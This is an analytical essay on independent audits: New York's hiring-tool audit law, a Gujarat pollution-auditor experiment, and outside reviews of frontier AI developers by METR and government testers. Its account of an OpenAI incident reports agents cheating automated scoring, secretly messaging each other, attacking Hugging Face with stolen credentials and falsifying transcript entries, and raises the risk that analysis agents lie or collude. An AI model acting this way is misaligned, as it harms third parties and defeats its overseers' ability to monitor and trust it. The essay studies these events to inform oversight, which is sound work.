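Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's intention but did not think it had produced an effective audit system. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. In the last round of public comments, civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the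 city kept it. Some auditors then found that clients first asked whether the audit was worth paying for.

Auditors often needed data from vendors, but the law did not require vendors to cooperate. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the data, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer. Some clients shared little data at first, then gave full access after early results suggested a problem. The extra data may have been needed to understand the problem, but sharing it only after a bad result means that only unfavourable findings are re-examined and could change.

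The choice of data can decide an audit's result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law does not stop an employer from leaving out certain periods if it discloses the choice. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results". Auditors also said that people in the field still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

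Employers that use the same tool may also share an audit of their combined data, as long as each one that has used the tool contributes its records. In a hypothetical example, ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine advance half of each group, while the tenth advances half the men but only a quarter of the women. The tenth employer's own ratio of women's to men's advancement rates is 0.5, but it may publish the combined ratio of 0.95.

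Interviewees disagreed about what independence required. Some auditors thought they could advise a client on fixing its tool and still audit it, while others refused to do both. A few early audits came from another department of the employer, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against employment ties.

### Some employers changed their practice

The law had some effect on employers. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others avoided the tools too, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Auditors also said that some clients wrote down for the first time what their system did, and that some employees began to feel entitled to a say in its use.

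Whether applicants benefited is much less certain. An employer that drops a biased tool may go back to recruiters who are also biased, and no one is required to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions. The city also has no central collection of audit reports, so researchers cannot easily track a tool's ratios from year to year.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This suited the law poorly, because applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, and a non-compliant employer has failed to give them one. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years.

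In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

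The 17 remain "potential" because no tribunal has ruled on them. Even if half proved unfounded, the department would have missed most of the rest. According to the Comptroller, it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. If it reviewed only companies that had posted an audit, as DLA Piper's description suggests, it could not have caught those that had posted nothing.

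The Comptroller's staff also called 311, the city's information line, to ask about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75 percent of these test calls, so those calls never reached the department. The blog post reports 12 calls, which would mean nine were misrouted. Twelve calls are too few for a precise rate, but the failures suggest that the low number of complaints was a poor measure of how many employers were breaking the law.

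The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also said it would interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help it judge whether the law covers a tool, but it would also need records of how recruiters used the scores.

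### A tougher regulator in 2026

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

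No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public in 2026, and the audit duty seems unchanged. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, and could use them to find out from a sample of employers that have posted nothing which hiring software they use and how much weight they give its scores. The answers would supply the number that Wright and colleagues could not find from outside.

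## What happened when pollution auditors no longer depended on the firms they audited

Employers in New York usually choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, and most of the published results look good. The city never tried another arrangement, so we can't tell from its record how much the payment matters. In 2009, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat joined four economists in an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors for about half the factories in the study, picked at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the effects on the audits and on pollution in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

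### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspectors were not enforcing the pollution limits. Each factory in the study had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

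Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average for an audit, but the work at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy and supported this one, neither the regulator nor the industry nor the auditors thought the system was working.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit for particles in smoke, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Of those readings, 73 percent fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Plants trying to save money might have cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, so the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. The colleges found 59 percent of plants above the limit,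 compared with the 7 percent the auditors had reported.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Apparently it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Across all the pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the colleges' measurements.

### Four changes to the audits

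The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
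3. Engineering colleges measured again at a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant and typically about ten days after the audit. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they were not competing for the work.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

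Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants under the old system, and those plants' auditors did not expect this. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit report. Including plants without reports mattered because about 30 percent of plants in each group filed none in a given year, and the researchers suspected that some especially dirty plants were among them.

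### More honest audits and somewhat less pollution

Under the new arrangement, the gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by about 81 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution when the plant wasn't paying it. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from better auditors joining the scheme, or from the extra income itself, since a firm could have spent that on better work for all its clients.

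Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new arrangement, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell in the suspicious range just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

The plants changed their behavior less than the auditors did. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with independent auditors (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader than it was.

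The average also depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. That seems right to me for policy too, since regulators most want to reach the worst polluters, but the estimate then depends heavily on a small number of plants.

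The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A plant can cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. One measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre where the water got no further treatment, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring that average to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

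The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70 percent when they found one above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect little more than a letter, even if its auditor reported honestly.

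### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool and the repeat measurements each contributed. The sample was too small to test each change alone, and some would probably have failed that way. Without checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. If plants could still pick their auditors, auditors would have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency even with checks in place.

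Auditors' bonus pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but no randomly chosen group went without it, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

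The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They measured results for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### Gujarat after the experiment

Gujarat adopted the main reforms in 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee, and software assigns their auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

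The later record is less encouraging. India's public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, mostly on large plants such as refineries and power stations. According to *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution, only six calculated the total amount of air pollution, and five of those totals were wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The regulator had not raised the missing totals with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

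This evidence does not prove that auditors had gone back to inventing numbers, because emissions vary from day to day, and the state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations rather than totals. But assigning auditors at random did not make the regulator read their reports carefully, and 105 of its 513 posts were vacant by 2021.

India's national audit rules of 2025 apply only part of what was learned in Gujarat. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules again let companies hire their own auditors. The rules forbid other business ties between a company and its auditor but do not address the conflict of interest that arises when the company pays the auditor.

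### What would carry over to AI

An AI auditor who hopes for another contract has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI, because it depended on an agreed way to measure pollution, a legal limit and a cheap repeat test.

Because there was an agreed way to measure pollution, the colleges could show that an auditor's number was false. But two AI auditors who attack the same chatbot with different prompts may honestly report different failure rates. Paying them for agreement with a second test could do harm, since they would earn the most by guessing which attacks the second tester would use and ignoring unusual ones.

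The regulator used the legal limit to decide which readings to act on. Most AI systems have no such numerical limit (the EU AI Act, for example, requires "appropriate" robustness), so a regulator might not act on an honest report of a 2 percent failure rate. Brundage and colleagues add that frontier developers' own claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

Repeating a test can also be expensive. A full year's audit in Gujarat cost the pool about $900. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use alone investigating a single incident involving AI agents. That investigation was much larger than a routine test, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of repeating one. Repeating the test of the sign-reading camera with 299 new photographs would be fairly cheap.

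A version of the Gujarat scheme could work now for claims as narrow as that one. In one way it would be easier than with pollution, because a developer can preserve the exact version that the auditor tested, while a factory's smoke changes by the hour. But two honest samples can differ by chance, so a single repeat test would be weak evidence against an auditor, and the regulator would have to compare results over many audits.

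An auditor's search for attacks needs a different kind of check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for a report secretly changes the thing under inspection to see whether the inspector notices. A regulator could do this by planting a known weakness in a copy of a model. An auditor who missed it would not necessarily be dishonest, but customers would want to know that the auditor had missed it.

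Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise, so a random draw might assign biosecurity experts to look for deception. The regulator could limit the draw to qualified groups, but if there were only two or three, the developer could often guess which one would be chosen. Longer assignments might suit AI better, because an auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works.

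### Who else could pay

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most assessments of frontier AI today. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how they perform.

An industry levy, paid into a pool run by a regulator or another independent body, would come closest to Gujarat's arrangement. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours a central fund or a regulator that picks the auditor, along with a board that could discipline auditors and make companies rotate them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes the drawbacks of having a public body appoint private auditors. The extra bureaucracy may delay audits and reduce their number, and a private auditor may get less access than a public authority would. The company could also still influence the auditor by buying other services from it, although banning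 such sales would remove much of that influence.

Insurers could pay for the audits instead. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they should want accurate audits. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers, and most insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies. Even an insurer that does cover AI has little financial reason to examine the risk of a disaster far larger than the policy's limit, because it would pay no more than that limit.

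Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could also share the cost. But each would benefit from an audit the others paid for, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. They would probably need an industry body to collect the money.

Philanthropic funding means the developer doesn't pay the evaluator directly, but Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators' donors have ties to the AI industry and that staff move between evaluators and the industry. This is a good reason to disclose donors' investments, but it doesn't show which way the funding would bias findings, since a donor who fears AI might prefer alarming ones.

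Developers could also keep paying evaluators, but under stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Illinois law also bans payment that depends on an evaluator's findings.

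These terms do not cover rewards that come later. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation and worries about losing both the job and any future invitation if the report is critical. Changing who pays would not remove that worry as long as the developer decides which evaluators to let in. In Gujarat, a plant could not refuse its assigned auditor, however harsh the last report.

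## Outside reviews of frontier developers: METR's work and four proposed levels of assurance

Frontier developers can refuse auditors, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which outsiders get access, for how long, and what they may publish. In 2026 both companies gave access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff read internal records, questioned employees and published their findings. How much readers should trust those findings depends on what METR could see and how much it had to take on the companies' word. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for grading audits on both.

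### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits in which an outside body checks a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and judges the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. These audits would examine the whole company, including models that only employees use, because a model can do harm without going on sale. They would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

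Some audits would go much deeper than others, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks, but cannot exclude a serious deception.
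- **AAL-4:** The auditor has the same broad view and can also rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Suppose a developer says that only 20 employees can copy the weights of its best model. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the access policy and a list of names from the security team. At AAL-2, it might also question engineers and inspect access records from several departments. At AAL-3, it might collect those records itself instead of asking for them. At AAL-4, it would have to establish that nobody had altered the records and that no second copy of the model was stored on a server the company hadn't disclosed.

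In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of assurance then in practice. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and want funders to pay for research and early trials. AAL-4 is difficult because an auditor who searches for a hidden server and finds none has not proved that none exists. Testing for adversarial attacks has a similar problem.

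The paper's many authors include three people from METR and two from AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1. Both organisations would gain from more demand for outside assessment. However, the paper's scale puts the best current work on its lowest level, which hardly promotes that work.

### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

Frontier developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. If this makes progress much faster, a company could be using far more capable models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.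 AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

In that study, METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

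The benchmark data covered unreleased models, and METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which outsiders can't tell from product launches alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

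Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not have been surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before that, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

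The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only possible errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The figure fell to 1.4 when the calculation included models from all developers.

METR offered two explanations for that lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If the baseline was really 13 points a year instead of 10, then 19 points a year is only about one and a half times as fast.

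The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

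In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and all ten may fail.

### What METR could not print

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states near the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

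Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to Brinsa. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

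Anthropic's argument has some force, since a company worried about the pace of AI has a reason not to publish ways to increase it. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any good evidence about whether AI caused the acceleration, because outsiders need to know which parts of the research AI sped up, and competitors could use the same information. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

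### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR also read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but a figure above two still seemed plausible to it.

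From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below its threshold, whereas Anthropic thought it might be above it.

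In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with the report's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It disputed only the claim about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company could cross it while the risk was still low.

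In an earlier, harsher review in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how employees used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked one way research could speed up substantially.

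### What Anthropic did next

The clearest change was in access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and had started talks with more. A critical review in May evidently did not stop Anthropic from inviting METR. Anthropic presented the access as part of its September commitment to stronger outside assessment, and did not attribute it to any particular review.

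Anthropic also changed its position on the threshold. Cotra reports that in the week of METR's November 5 publication, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

The order of events does not establish that METR forced the admission. Anthropic had privately thought it plausible in August that the acceleration exceeded two. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly named AI's role in building the next AI as a leading concern. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose awkward facts. And Anthropic said it based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

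METR may still have had some influence. Anthropic's staff answered METR's questions for eleven weeks and saw its text before publication to redact it. Drafts of the filing from before and after the staff saw METR's estimate would be much better evidence than the dates. Outsiders do not have those drafts, but a future agreement could let an evaluator see them.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The exercises' creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved in the intended way. Many agents with impossible exercises tried to cheat the automated scoring, found a way to exchange messages, and worked together for days.

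OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they cooperated, and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had earlier recommended for any such investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour.

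Under the agreement, METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period METR reviewed, from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised its own infrastructure after July 13, but METR examined neither. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done, but could not tell the public whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or whether the same thing could happen again.

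The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but they are a poor guide to how many agents joined in, because the selection tends to omit those that stayed out. In its drafts, METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

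The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers during six days on site. It could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated after the incident and made unavailable even to its own researchers.

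To check whether their collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message, missing agents could still have written up to about 3 percent of all messages, by the same arithmetic as for the road signs.

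METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Their written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted information about how the scoring worked, and that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Some agents collected information for the others at the risk of failing their own exercises. METR also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications it found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out larger ones.

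About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR made in partnership with OpenAI and published on June 26. The agents began to use the message board twelve days later. Even a flawless evaluation of the public model would not have covered most of the agents involved, which is a good argument for auditing companies as well as products.

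### Free credits and an unreliable analyst

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in those six days, free of charge. METR's rules forbid payment from the companies it reviews but allow free use of their models. Free credits are less tempting than a fee because the investigators can't spend them on salaries, but METR could not have worked that fast without them. An independent fund of the kind proposed for auditors' fees could also pay for computing.

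The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the team had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. METR could not rule out that the agents reading the transcripts lied in their analysis, particularly because reading about collusion might have made them more likely to collude. It did not notice any lying, but was not confident that it would have.

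Ordinary mistakes were easier to document. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials and gave its work an innocent-looking description, and the first analysis agent did not plainly call this malicious. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved.

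The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and they expect that some errors remain. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, so people could have looked for errors where the two models disagreed. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts, perhaps on its own premises, and both companies might object to that.

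OpenAI's redactions were lighter than Anthropic's. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the text. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

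The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of several companies. It had contested only some of the redactions, left out a few unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

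The review's one definite effect on OpenAI's conduct was that the company handed over more complete data after METR criticised the first set. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI also drew on METR's work for its own technical report, released at the same time. Any effect on OpenAI's safeguards is harder to trace because METR did not examine the repairs. According to The Decoder, METR would like fuller investigations after such incidents, in which investigators would look for the training that had reinforced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedy dealt with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

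### Faults that government testers found

The best-documented repairs have followed tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examine frontier models by agreement with the developers. Some of the figures on these repairs come from the developers. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale and carries out tasks online for its users. An attack that exploited the flaws worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to repairs. Anthropic said the same month that it had let both bodies test prototypes of its safeguards before deployment, and that one of their findings led it to restructure the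 safeguards instead of patching the one fault.

The cause of the developers' changes is much clearer here than with Anthropic's threshold. When a developer fixes a specific flaw a day after a tester reports it, it's hard to think of another explanation. However, the developers chose which cases to describe and did not say how many reported weaknesses they left open. Closing one route also doesn't stop an attacker from finding another. Neither government body could have blocked a release if the developer had declined to act.

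### Where these reviews fall on the scale

The government tests fit AAL-1. The testers can try to break the safeguards themselves, so they rely less on the company's claims than someone who only reads its documents. But they examine one system at a time, for as long as the developer allows, and they learn little about how the company makes decisions or secures its servers.

METR's investigation at OpenAI also belongs at AAL-1, even though METR had access to evidence that few outsiders have ever seen. It covered one incident over 18 days, OpenAI extracted the data, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete and unedited. METR's own checks made serious omissions less likely, but a company that wanted to alter the data would still have had the opportunity. Nobody suggests that OpenAI did so.

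METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2. METR saw data on staffing, compute and unreleased models, interviewed employees over eleven weeks, and studied the company's research as a whole. In its review of the Risk Report, METR compared a public claim with the private evidence, which is the core of an audit. The work falls short of AAL-2 because it covered only one of the many risks in Brundage and colleagues' proposal, and because Anthropic could decline requests. The employee-like access that METR has had since October might bring its work somewhat closer to AAL-2, if its staff can look things up without asking and pursue questions that Anthropic did not suggest.

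None of these reviews comes close to AAL-3 or AAL-4. METR has acknowledged that its review practices would not work if a developer tried to game them. That may not matter much with a cooperative company, but a law requiring reviews of every developer would also cover uncooperative ones.

A high level of assurance would not by itself solve the problem of redactions, because the scale measures how much the auditor can know. METR knew much more about Anthropic than about OpenAI's precautions, yet the public can check METR's conclusions about the Hugging Face attack better than those about Anthropic's research.

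### Why developers hold evidence back

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to have outside evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. But every evaluator who sees a secret is another person who could leak or lose it.

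Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers for the same reason. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could reasonably cite these incidents when refusing to let data leave its premises.

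METR's answer is to limit who knows what. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename even among colleagues. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may see. Using an AI system this way would have the same problems METR had with its AI analysts, and nobody could check the summary against the original.

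These measures address leaks from the evaluator, but they don't help readers understand why the evaluator reached its conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI. The science is young, companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can debate it.

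The comparison with accounting supports Cotra. Investors accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. METR's team disagreed about the speed of Anthropic's research after eleven weeks with the data, so another competent team might well have reached a different figure. For a narrower question, such as whether the company limits access to its weights as it says, a confidential check with a short public verdict seems good enough.

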